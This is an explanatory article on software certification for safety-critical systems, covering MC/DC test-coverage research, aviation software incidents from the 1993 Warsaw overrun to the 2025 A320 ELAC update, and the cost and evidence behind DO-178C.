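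| Test (L, R, I) | *ground*, correct code | *ground*, faulty code | Reverser, correct code | Reverser, faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | True | True | Unlocks | Unlocks |
| FFT | False | False | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| TTF | True | True | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| TFF | True | False | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| FTF | True | False | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| TFT | True | False | Unlocks | Stays locked |

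The first five tests achieve complete MC/DC of the two-step program, with or without the mistake, and the faulty program passes all five. In TFF and FTF, the mistake gives *ground* the wrong value, but the reverser stays locked because the throttle is above idle. Only a one-wheel landing at idle, such as TFT, exposes the fault. MC/DC of the one-line version requires such a landing if the program evaluates every condition, but MC/DC of the two-step version does not.

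Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, measured how much this matters in practice. They produced two equivalent versions of six realistically sized avionics systems, which managed cockpit displays or flight guidance, and of two small teaching examples. The split version of each used many intermediate variables, and the combined version folded most of them back into longer expressions. They used a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach, to generate tests that achieved all the MC/DC possible on the split version, and then ran those tests on the combined version.

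On the six avionics systems, the tests achieved between 13.6% and 88.3% of the achievable MC/DC on the combined version. The average shortfall was 29.5%. The worst case was a display manager consisting almost entirely of Boolean logic, where 23 tests were enough for the split version but the combined version needed 463. The teaching examples showed almost no effect because their decisions were already simple.

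Splitting also hid redundant logic. In one flight guidance prototype, tests could satisfy 91% of the MC/DC obligations in the split version but only 42% in the combined one. Many conditions in that program could never affect its behaviour. Engineers are supposed to find such code by investigating coverage gaps, but most of the gaps were missing from the split version.

This experiment measured coverage, not faults found. A follow-up by Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, seeded faults into four avionics systems. Tests generated from the split versions found 18% to 99% fewer faults in the combined versions than tests generated from the combined versions did. Tests generated from the combined versions generally achieved complete MC/DC on the split ones, but this approach required 125% to 1,567% more tests.

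A company can therefore spend less on testing by splitting expressions, and the coverage report will still show 100%. Programmers also split expressions for clarity or speed, so a reviewer cannot take it as a sign of bad faith. The 2016 study recommends that teams keep whatever structure they like but measure MC/DC on a version with the expressions combined. The same problem occurs in modelling tools such as Simulink, where each "and" or "or" block counts as its own decision, so coverage measured on the model is the weakest form of MC/DC.

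### Tests generated to reach coverage

A tool generated the tests in these experiments solely to achieve coverage. To find out whether such tests are effective, Staats, Gay and two colleagues compared them in 2012 with random tests of the same total size. Gay, Staats and colleagues published a larger version of the study in 2015, *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*. It used four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a shuttle docking with the space station, and two parts of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient.

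Gay and colleagues created up to 250 faulty copies of each system, each with one small change, such as a wrong operator. They generated tests for MC/DC with a model checker and discarded any that added no coverage. For each resulting set, they drew random tests with the same total number of steps. The table gives the median share of seeded faults that each kind of test found when they checked only the system's outputs, as testers usually do.

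| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral flight guidance | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Display manager 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Display manager 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion manager | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Random tests found more faults than the model checker's tests on all four avionics systems. The model checker tends to produce short tests that change a few inputs and leave the rest at zero or false. These tests reach the condition they are meant to cover and then stop, often before a wrong internal value has affected any output. When the researchers checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the same tests found 89% to 100% of the faults in the avionics systems.

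The other three systems are harder to explore. Much of the docking software runs only after a particular sequence of events, which random inputs almost never produce. The random tests met less than half of the docking software's MC/DC obligations, while the generated tests met 92%. The generated tests outperformed the random ones but were still inadequate, because they missed more than three quarters of the docking faults.

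For the infusion pump, the researchers also had an earlier version with ten real faults. Most were omissions. For example, the software had no way to handle a request to start an infusion that arrived together with a request to cancel it. In the infusion manager, only 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests, again with only outputs checked. This is a crude measure, because one failing test is enough to reveal a fault, and the researchers could not tell which fault caused which failure. Still, the result is unsurprising, because coverage is measured only on existing code and so cannot show what is missing.

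DO-178C does not accept tests written from the code, so a defender of the standard could argue that these results are evidence against that practice and not against the standard. Gay and colleagues expect some teams to write tests from the code anyway. Tools now make this easy, and enforcing the rule depends largely on the tester's honesty. Lee and Nam also warn that generated tests can overfit to coverage.

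### Requiring the effect to reach an output

Several of the same researchers proposed a stricter criterion to deal with both problems. *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Whalen, Gay and colleagues, 2013) requires each condition to affect not only the decision that contains it but also something the tester checks, usually an output of the whole program.

Let *P(t)* be the output of program *P* in test *t*, and let *P[true/c](t)* be the output if condition *c* is forced to be true at that point while the rest of the program stays the same. For every condition *c*, the set of tests must include some test *t* and some test *u* for which

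**P(t) ≠ P[true/c](t) and P(u) ≠ P[false/c](u)**

Under observable MC/DC, test TFF no longer counts towards L in the two-step reverser program, because forcing L to false changes *ground* but leaves the reverser locked. Test TFT does count, because forcing L to false would lock a reverser that should be unlocked. Observable MC/DC therefore requires the one-wheel landings at idle however the programmer divides the expression.

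Running a modified copy of the program for every condition would be slow, so Whalen and colleagues use an approximation. They give each condition a tag, which moves through the calculation with the values the condition influences and disappears where another value masks it. The condition counts as covered if its tag reaches an output, possibly several cycles later. This method slightly overestimates coverage. For example, if a program sets an output to 0 whether a condition is true or false, the tag still reaches the output, although the condition has no effect on it.

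The experiment used four avionics systems and the controller of a microwave oven, each in a split and a combined version, with 250 seeded faults per system before the removal of changes that had no effect. These are the median shares of faults found when checking only outputs:

| System | Split: MC/DC | Split: observable MC/DC | Combined: MC/DC | Combined: observable MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
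| Display manager 1 | 3% | 91% | 82% | 88% |
| Display manager 2 | 77% | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 55% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 41% | 98% | 80% | 96% |
| Microwave oven | 59% | 93% | 73% | 95% |

Recombining the expressions in the first display manager raised the share of faults that MC/DC tests found from 3% to 82%. Observable MC/DC did well on both versions, and code structure hardly affected it. Checking all the internal variables would also help ordinary MC/DC, but someone would then have to work out the correct values of hundreds of variables for every test.

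The stricter criterion required more tests: 236 instead of 26 for the split version of the first display manager. More of its obligations were also impossible to meet. In the split version of the microwave controller, tests could satisfy 69% of them, compared with 99% for ordinary MC/DC. A model checker can prove that the rest are impossible, but a team without one would have to justify each of them to the authority by hand.

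In the 2015 study, tests generated for observable MC/DC found more seeded faults than random tests on all seven systems when only outputs were checked. The results on the pump's real faults were mixed. In the infusion manager, 40% of the observable MC/DC tests failed, compared with 30% of the random tests. In the alarm software, the figures were 40% and about 94%, but nearly every random test there hit the same fault, which made the software miss any alarm raised in its first step. A 40% failure rate would also have alerted a tester. Nearly all the evidence for observable MC/DC still comes from seeded faults and from tests generated by a model checker.

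### Coverage and the number of tests

Outside avionics, researchers have argued for years about whether coverage of any kind predicts how many faults a set of tests finds. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) gave the best-known negative answer in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' tests for five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured each subset's coverage and how many seeded faults it found.

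Across subsets of all sizes, coverage and fault finding had a moderate to high correlation. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation usually fell to between low and moderate, and stricter forms of coverage predicted fault finding no better than statement coverage did. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a short review of the study, concludes from this that the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

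A second study from the same conference found the opposite. Gopinath and two colleagues compared whole test suites across 250 Java projects, without drawing subsets. Statement coverage correlated strongly with the share of seeded faults found, and adding the number of tests to their model did not improve it. Gopinath and Holmes, one from each side, later joined Chen and others to re-examine the contradiction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020).

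Chen and colleagues argue that the number of tests is not a confounder (an outside factor that distorts the comparison) and that experimenters should not hold it fixed. An invented example shows how holding it fixed can mislead. A program has ten equal functions and one good test for each. Three tests cover 30% of the code and find the faults in three functions, while eight tests cover 80% and find the faults in eight, so coverage predicts fault finding very well. But if we compare only sets of five tests, each set covers exactly 50%, and coverage cannot explain why some sets find more faults than others. Holding the number of tests fixed removes nearly all the variation in coverage, because developers raise coverage by adding tests.

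The two analyses therefore apply to different decisions. The analysis in which coverage and size rise together is relevant to a developer deciding whether to write more tests for untested code. The analysis at equal size is relevant to someone choosing between two sets of 100 tests, and it shows that coverage is a weak guide to that choice. Equal size was also the right control when Gay and colleagues compared coverage-based tests with random ones, because they were studying which way of choosing tests works better for the same number of steps.

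Neither side tested conditions close to those of a Level A project. The full test sets that Inozemtseva and Holmes drew from covered between 27% and 91% of statements. Their strictest measure, modified condition coverage, is related to MC/DC but not identical to it, and no full set exceeded 70% on it. Some of the older experiments they review found that coverage mattered only at very high levels. A low correlation among partly tested Java programs is therefore weak evidence about the value of closing the last few coverage gaps in software that already has tests for every requirement.

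### Two cases from the field

Britain's Ministry of Defence had independent analysts examine the software of the C-130J transport aircraft after its developers had completed the work for DO-178B. The analysts used static analysis, which looks for errors in code without running it. *Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis* (German and Mooney, 2001) reports that the certified code still contained errors, a few of them important for safety. The analysts found no significant difference between Level A and Level B software, but a much larger difference between programming languages.

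MC/DC is the main extra testing requirement at Level A, so this result counts against the idea that it removes many faults that Level B testing misses. The evidence is weak, though, because the Level A and Level B programs did different jobs and came from different suppliers. If the Level A programs were harder to write, MC/DC could have removed many faults and still left them no better than the Level B programs. Static analysis also finds some kinds of error more easily than others, and many of the anomalies it reports are harmless.

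Developers voluntarily adopted MC/DC for SQLite, a small database engine built into most phones and web browsers. According to the project's own account, *How SQLite Is Tested*, the tests cover every branch of the core and achieve full MC/DC. The developers have written about 590 times as much test code as database code. Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, said on the CoRecursive podcast in 2021 that reaching this level of coverage took a year of 60-hour weeks, and that bug reports from Android phones then stopped. The developers also credit full coverage with letting them change one part of the code without breaking another.

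A year of writing tests would probably have produced part of that benefit under any coverage criterion. The developers also base their claim of full MC/DC on branch coverage. They regard the two measures as almost equivalent in C, but the results differ for decisions like the reverser's.

Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs, kept finding flaws after SQLite had reached full coverage. In 2015 the security researcher Michał Zalewski found about twenty crashing inputs with little effort. In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory error in an extension, outside the fully covered core, before the code reached an official release. In 2025 it found another in the core, where a query could contain more aggregate terms than the program had room for. Such errors depend on particular data values, so a test can execute a branch without triggering them.

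In the SQLite developers' experience, MC/DC makes code reliable in normal use and fuzzing makes it resistant to attack. They see a conflict between the two methods. MC/DC discourages defensive checks for situations that should never arise, because no ordinary test can reach those situations, but the checks protect a program from hostile input.

### Coverage as a check and coverage as a target

Another comparison in the 2015 study is closer to the way DO-178C uses coverage. The researchers generated a pool of 1,000 random tests, without targeting the code, and kept those that added MC/DC. On the vertical flight guidance system, the selected tests found 81.9% of the seeded faults, compared with 76.6% for random test sets of equal size and only 59.3% for tests generated to reach MC/DC. On the second display manager, the selected tests found 90.9% and the random sets 88.1%. These gains over random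 tests were small, and there was almost no gain on the docking and pump systems because the pool never came near full coverage.

MC/DC therefore helped a little when it measured tests from another source, but did harm when a tool generated tests to satisfy it. HETE-2 fits this pattern. The engineers found the paddle error by asking why a comparison was never true. A tool that set the variable to 1 would have covered the branch and left the error in place.

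Both uses can produce a final figure of 100%, so a reviewer learns more from the coverage that the requirements-based tests achieved on their first run and from what the team did about each gap. If the first run reached 93% and the team traced the gaps to two missing requirements and a coding error, the measurement served its purpose. If the team added 300 tests in a week and closed every gap without changing the requirements or the code, the reviewer should ask where the expected results came from.

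None of these experiments isolates what Level A adds. An experiment that did would extend the same program's requirements-based tests once to decision coverage and once to MC/DC, then count the real faults that only the MC/DC set found. The closest thing to such a count comes from HETE-2, where it was one harmless error.

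## The safety record of certified software in service

Airliners have carried software developed to DO-178B since the 1990s. Investigators have not blamed a coding error in such software for the loss of any airliner in passenger service, but software that met its requirements has contributed to accidents that killed hundreds of people.

### What people claim, and over how many hours

The usual claim for the standard is narrow. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* stated in 2022 that nobody had ascribed a hull loss (an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond repair) in passenger service to DO-178B software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. The claim leaves out less severe accidents, flights outside passenger service, failures never traced to software, and software that correctly implemented faulty requirements.

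| Words in the claim | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| "hull loss" | Events that injured people but left the aircraft repairable, such as the Qantas upset of 2008 |
| "in passenger service" | Military, cargo and test flights, such as the 2015 test-flight crash of an A400M transport whose engine computers lacked essential data |
| "ascribed" | Faults that investigators did not find, or did not name as a cause |
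| "developed to RTCA/DO-178B" | Older programs, including those on the first A320s, which entered service in 1988 |
| "to implement its requirements correctly" | Programs that met their requirements when the requirements were unsafe |

Turning the claim into a failure rate also requires the number of hours flown. The paper cites Boeing's count of 27,012 commercial jets in service. If each flies about 3,000 hours a year, the fleet logs some 80 million hours a year. The fleet was much smaller in the 1990s, so the total since 1993 is probably between one and two billion hours. Nobody seems to have published how many of those hours were flown with DO-178B software. If it was one billion, the formula for failure-free testing gives 95% confidence that coding errors in such software destroy an airliner less than three times per billion hours. If it was half a billion, the limit rises to six times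 per billion hours.

The limit of one in a billion hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition, and the regulators who set it assumed about 100 such conditions per aircraft. The limit for all systems together is therefore one catastrophe in ten million hours, and the record for coding errors is at least 16 times better than that.

But the figure is an average over many programs, and a new program has no hours in service. An average can also hide one bad design. After the first of the two 737 MAX accidents, an FAA analysis estimated that there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet without a correction to the aircraft. The figure also counts only destroyed aircraft, so it excludes every software failure from which the pilots recovered.

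Software failure rates are much harder to find than accident rates. *Avionics software problem occurrence rates* (Shooman, 1996) addressed the question thirty years ago, when most of the software in service predated DO-178B. Airworthiness directives, in which authorities order repairs, are a more current source. For example, EASA's *Engine* (2026) requires the replacement of the control software on LEAP-1A engines, which power some A320-family aircraft, from 25 March 2026. A count of directives shows how often authorities found something worth correcting, but not how often the software failed or in how many hours.

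### Requirements that specified unsafe behaviour

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on one main landing gear leg, and the other touched down about nine seconds later. The requirements allowed the ground spoilers, which press the aircraft onto its wheels, and the thrust reversers to deploy only when both legs carried weight. The software delayed deployment, as required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing two people.

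The thrust reverser in the earlier example unlocks when the sensor on either wheel signals contact. That rule would have avoided the delay at Warsaw, but it lets one faulty sensor unlock the reverser in the air. Neither an "and" condition nor an "or" condition is safe in every situation. A tester who checks the code against the requirement will not find out which is worse.

Another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo on 17 July 2007, and 199 people died. One of its thrust reversers was out of use, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever into reverse. The software's requirements called for both levers to be at idle or reverse before it deployed equipment that slows the aircraft.

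The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft had a new function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. MCAS took that angle from one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* concludes that the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly.

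The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, examined the aircraft's certification in 2019 and found that the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on each MCAS movement of the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Its engineers had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and respond quickly. They had not simulated the false sensor reading, which set off several other warnings at the same time.

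No software objective seems likely to have prevented any of these four accidents. DO-178C requires a check that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and as far as is known, they did. More structural coverage would have added evidence about code that was already correct. Sending derived requirements back to the safety engineers helps only when the unsafe behaviour comes from the software team's own design choices, but here the mistakes were in higher-level decisions about what the aircraft should do. The safety assessment of the whole system was the check that could have caught them, and for MCAS the obvious time to repeat it was when Boeing increased the function's authority.

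Defenders of DO-178C can fairly say that the standard does not cover this work. That is a reason not to blame it, but it also limits what a passenger can conclude from the clean record on coding errors.

### Faults that passed the tests

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth when it pitched up sharply, gained about 3,000 feet and slowed until the stall warning sounded. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the upset to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. One of the unit's accelerometers had failed in 2001, and the unit had kept working without it, as its designers intended. When another accelerometer failed on this flight, a software fault let the unit use readings from the one that had failed in 2001.

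According to the ATSB, the test requirements did not include this combination of conditions, so nobody tested it. Robustness tests are supposed to cover failed sensors, and a test that simulated one accelerometer failing, the unit restarting and then another accelerometer failing might have exposed the fault. Structural coverage would probably not have prompted anyone to write such a test, because simpler tests can run the same code. The FAA ordered airlines to return to an earlier version of the software.

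Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitched down twice without a command over the Indian Ocean on 7 October 2008, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data units was sending occasional false spikes in angle of attack. The flight control computers filtered out a spike by using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike arrived just as that period ended, they treated it as valid data. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, quotes the ATSB's finding that this "design limitation" could make the computers pitch the aircraft down in a very rare situation.

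The software would have passed a test with one spike and most tests with two. Of DO-178C's objectives, the one on accurate algorithms is most likely to lead a reviewer to such a fault, if the reviewer asks what happens when the filter stops ignoring its input. A robustness test that varied the gap between spikes could also have found it. The A330's designers did most of their work before DO-178B appeared, so the case is weak evidence about the current standard.

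Unusually, the investigation produced a failure rate. The ATSB knew of no other pitch-down from this cause in 28 million flight hours by the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. That rate is within the usual limit for a hazardous failure, one in 10 million hours. But because it is based on a single event, it is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million.

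In 2015, the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 left powered for 248 days could lose all AC power. Each generator has a control unit with a software counter that overflows after 248 days, causing the unit to shut down to protect itself. That period matches a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 2³¹ ticks, or 248.6 days. Boeing found the problem in the laboratory, and the FAA told airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals until new software was ready.

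This fault is the clearest failure to meet an existing objective. DO-178C calls for reviewers to check source code for arithmetic overflow, and its guidance on robustness tests covers overflow in time-related functions. Structural coverage would not have revealed the fault, because the instruction that increments the counter runs on the first tick. Redundancy didn't help either, because the generators' separate control units ran the same software and would all fail at once if they had been switched on at the same time.

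The counter also shows how a failure-free service record can mislead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives the example of a program that counts its own runs in 16 bits, works 65,535 times and fails the next time. A thousand 787s that each run for 200 days before a restart will accumulate 4.8 million failure-free hours, but none of those hours test how the software behaves on its 249th day without a restart.

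### The A320 update of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, the descent lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

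The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls pitch and roll, and a recent version of its software called L104. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss* reports that the update was meant to prevent loss of control. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In its notice to operators, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025), Airbus attributed the weakness to the combination of the ELAC hardware and the L104 software.

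EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Before the next passenger flight, airlines had to either return the affected aircraft to the previous software, L103+, or replace the computers. According to SIDC, around 6,000 aircraft were affected worldwide, and fewer than 100 were still grounded by 1 December. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft it covers needed the change, at three hours' work each. At worst, according to the directive, an elevator could move violently enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

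The official cause was still provisional in July 2026, more than eight months after the incident. The NTSB's record lists the investigation as ongoing and identifies a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026), the directive that replaced the emergency order that month, mentions only a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor. It keeps the ban on L104 and lets airlines install L103+ or another approved version.

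SIDC points out that no burst of solar protons was under way on 30 October, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more likely cause than a solar particle. Either kind of particle can flip a bit in a memory cell or processor register, an error engineers call a single event upset. During a solar storm two weeks after the incident, radiation specialists estimated that such upsets could reach about 60 an hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory.

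Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a new program can make an aircraft more vulnerable to an old hardware problem. Airliners mostly rely on redundant channels that outvote a faulty one, but software can add protection. The A380's landing gear software, which Daniels helped develop, kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted, and restored any copy that disagreed. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that lacked enough protection of this kind and that the other channels did not cross-check, but says this is a guess.

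If the guess is right, change impact analysis was the best chance to catch the problem. Someone adding a function to the ELAC should ask what the aircraft does if any of the function's stored values changes by itself. That question would lead to a derived requirement for spare copies of those values, and then to a robustness test that corrupts one copy. The companion volume DO-248C discusses these protections at length. The coverage report could still have shown full coverage, because a flipped bit changes the data and leaves the code's structure intact.

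### Where dangerous faults begin

Accident cases are a biased sample because people remember the dramatic ones. Robyn Lutz (1993) examined a less selective set at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 387 software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz compared the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft with the others and found that the dangerous ones came mostly from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

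Industrial control shows a similar pattern. *Out of Control*, first published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 1995, reviewed 34 incidents involving control systems. It traced 44% mainly to the specification, 21% to changes made after the system entered service, 15% to design and implementation, 15% to operation and maintenance, and 6% to installation. Bell and Thayer's *Software Requirements*, an earlier study at the American defence contractor TRW, found that two very different projects had surprisingly similar problems with their requirements.

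The errors Lutz studied surfaced in the later stages of testing, after the programmers had reviewed and tested their own modules. If earlier checks remove most coding mistakes, requirements errors will make up most of what remains, even if programmers made far more coding mistakes to begin with. So Lutz's results don't show that coding errors hardly matter. The Health and Safety Executive's sample is small and includes systems whose problems had little to do with software.

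The dangerous software errors on Voyager and Galileo also came mainly from requirements and interfaces, though both spacecraft launched before DO-178B existed, in 1977 and 1989. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by the standard's defenders, that the shortage of coding errors in accident reports proves its checks work. Careful teams seem to make this mix of errors whichever standard they follow.

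There is almost no published evidence on outcomes under IEC 61508. The Health and Safety Executive's incidents predate the standard, so they cannot show whether it worked, although they helped make the case for it. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on industrial safety systems, explains that the standard's software requirements mostly concern the development process, partly because nobody can measure software risk at the levels people hope for.

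At the lower integrity levels, too little operating experience is a weaker excuse for not checking failure rates. Suppose a SIL 2 shutdown function receives one demand every ten years. In three years, 10,000 such functions would receive the 3,000 demands needed to check the stricter limit of the SIL 2 band, one failure in 1,000 demands. Checking the looser limit, one failure in 100, would take only 300 demands. The result would be an average over many different products, and someone would have to separate software failures from mechanical ones such as stuck valves. The industry could still do this check if plant owners shared their records.

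### What else could explain the record

Graydon and Holloway (2015), of NASA, describe the use of these standards as an unplanned experiment. Companies build software to a standard, put it into service and find out later whether the systems are safe, but nobody collects the data that would show whether the standard made the difference. The companion paper, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, rejects the argument that aviation's good record shows its software standards work. Conformance and safety could both result from something else, such as developers who take great care. Nobody has measured the link between them, and assessors may apply the same standard more strictly in some places than in others.

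The cases suggest several of these other causes. On JetBlue 1230 the autopilot recovered the aircraft, and on the Malaysian 777 the captain did. Authorities still count on pilots when they judge software faults. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes a fault that could disengage the automated flight guidance during an aborted landing. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* that in October 2026 the FAA cleared a navigation problem in the 737 MAX 10, saying that pilots remain in control when it occurs.

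Repairing faults found in service matters at least as much. If airlines correct the whole fleet the first time each fault causes a failure, a program with five dangerous faults will cause at most about five failures, however many hours the fleet flies. Peter Bishop of Adelard used a mathematical model of this in 2013 to argue that software may not need to be ultra-reliable, provided that most failures do not become accidents. The A320 grounding fits his argument, since airlines took only days to remove a suspect program from thousands of aircraft after an incident that injured 22 people and killed none. The argument did not hold for Boeing in 2018, because the first failure destroyed an aircraft and the second happened before the fix arrived.

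Two further causes are harder to see in incident reports. First, a handful of experienced companies write most of the critical code, and they change it slowly. Some participants in the NASA workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. Second, other equipment improved over the same decades. Ground proximity warning systems, which run complex software, have prevented many crashes into terrain and so lowered the accident rate against which people judge everything else.

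These causes can't be separated because there is no comparison group. DO-178C is formally optional, but nearly every manufacturer of large airliners uses it, so there is no similar fleet with software that equally good companies developed without it. Neither the 737 MAX nor the spacecraft can serve as that comparison.

### How to test a standard

Testing whether a standard works requires a definition of success, and Graydon and Holloway found no agreed one. A standard might work by limiting how uncertain people are about the software's behaviour. It might prevent particular mistakes, or teach developers and keep incompetent firms out of the market. Or it might work because it lets officials refuse approval until a company improves its design, in which case the wording of the objectives would matter much less than who enforces them.

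They set out four ways to gather evidence.

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the effect | Count safety-related defects found after release in software built to different standards | Serious events are rare, industries differ in other ways, and companies keep the data private |
| Assess the parts | Run an experiment on each technique, such as MC/DC | Few experiments exist, and a technique's value may depend on what accompanies it |
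| Test necessary conditions | Ask whether assessors read an objective in the same way, or whether stricter levels have fewer dangerous faults | A bad result exposes a problem, but a good one does not show that the standard works |
| Look at past problems | Add a rule about missed deadlines and see whether later software misses fewer | The rule may cause new problems, and new kinds of system fail in new ways |

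The easiest way to start evaluating a standard is to test conditions it must meet to be effective. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, argue that assessors should be able to determine compliance objectively. A regulator could test this by giving the same evidence to ten assessors and comparing their verdicts. If they disagreed about half the objectives, the standard would fail the test, and nobody would have to wait for an accident to find out. The study of the C-130J's software in effect tested another condition, that Level A code should have fewer faults than Level B code, and found no significant difference.

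Measuring failures directly is close to hopeless at the strictest levels, where good software should not fail at all during the study. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose to test a different quantity, the confidence that a standard justifies in the software having no faults. In the simplest version, let *q* be the probability that a program has no dangerous fault, and let *p* be its failure rate per hour if it does have one. The probability of *T* hours without failure is then

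**q + (1 − q)e^(−pT)**

If *q* is the probability that a program has no dangerous fault, the probability that it runs without a dangerous failure never falls below *q*, however long it runs. If following the standard justifies 99% confidence that the program has no such fault, it has at least a 99% chance of running for the whole life of the fleet without a dangerous failure. Failure-free testing alone could not support this claim, because nobody could test the program for that long. This argument avoids that problem but requires a good value for *q*.

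People could check that value by surveying programs for dangerous faults. If *q* is 99%, about three programs in a survey of 300 should contain one. If engineers have already found such faults in 30, the standard justifies much less confidence than its users thought. Companies would need to share their problem reports for the survey. Undiscovered faults would make *q* look too high, so the survey could more easily show that a claimed value is inflated than confirm that it is correct.

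### The defenders' reply

Practitioners who worked on the standard find much of this criticism too abstract. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that following DO-178B falls far short of the assurance needed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues that nearly thirty years of service show that satisfying the standard's objectives has been sufficient for the software side of certification. It considers requirements the main weakness and recommends writing better ones, with formal languages and tools that can check whether they are complete and consistent.

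Defenders of the certification standards have a point when they place the burden of proof on critics. In 1993, a critic could reasonably expect some of the code then entering service to destroy an airliner. None of it has, over a statistically meaningful period. The critics have not named an alternative method with a better record, and a controlled trial is out of the question because it would require flying airliners on software developed without a standard.

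The objectives have been sufficient alongside redundant computers, trained pilots, experienced suppliers and authorities who can ground a fleet overnight, but nobody has seen how they perform without these safeguards. This matters little to an established manufacturer that updates a flight control computer once every few years, but a great deal to a new firm that meets all 71 objectives for an aircraft with no pilot and releases new software every month. The new firm would be relying on a safety record that those safeguards helped to produce.

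## What compliance costs

Many published figures for the cost of meeting DO-178C come from companies that sell tools or advice to applicants. The best-documented evidence is a 1999 survey about DO-178B, in which engineers rated costs but did not state them in dollars.

### What engineers said in 1999

*Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) analyses 292 replies to a survey of engineers, managers and certification specialists. The FAA commissioned the survey after manufacturers complained that software approval took too much time and money, and that parts of it added little. More than 70 US companies took part and chose their own respondents, who stood to benefit from lighter requirements. Only people with Level A experience answered the questions on MC/DC.

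| Activity | Called the cost substantial or worse | Would do as much, or almost as much, if DO-178B did not require it |
|---|---|---|
| MC/DC | 74% | 24% |
| Traceability | 55% | 66% |
| Independent verification | 48% | 58% |
| Tool qualification | 40% | Under 37% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |

Most respondents found traceability expensive but would keep doing it. Most would cut back MC/DC, and 71% said they had never or only rarely found an error with it. Of the 116 who had found errors with MC/DC, 21 said some were safety-critical. Several of those 21 may have been describing the same error, and a cheaper kind of coverage might have found it too.

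Hayhurst and Veerhusen note that people often blame MC/DC for much of the cost of verifying Level A software. They also quote Dupuy and Leveson's conclusion that MC/DC was "not significantly more expensive than achieving lower levels of code coverage" on the HETE-2 satellite, where coverage work took about 40% of the test time. The two views are compatible if the survey's respondents were rating the whole cost of coverage, most of which a Level B project also has to pay. Some teams also added unnecessary cost by doing structural coverage separately from requirements-based testing, which usually means designing a second set of tests. About a third of the Level A respondents worked this way.

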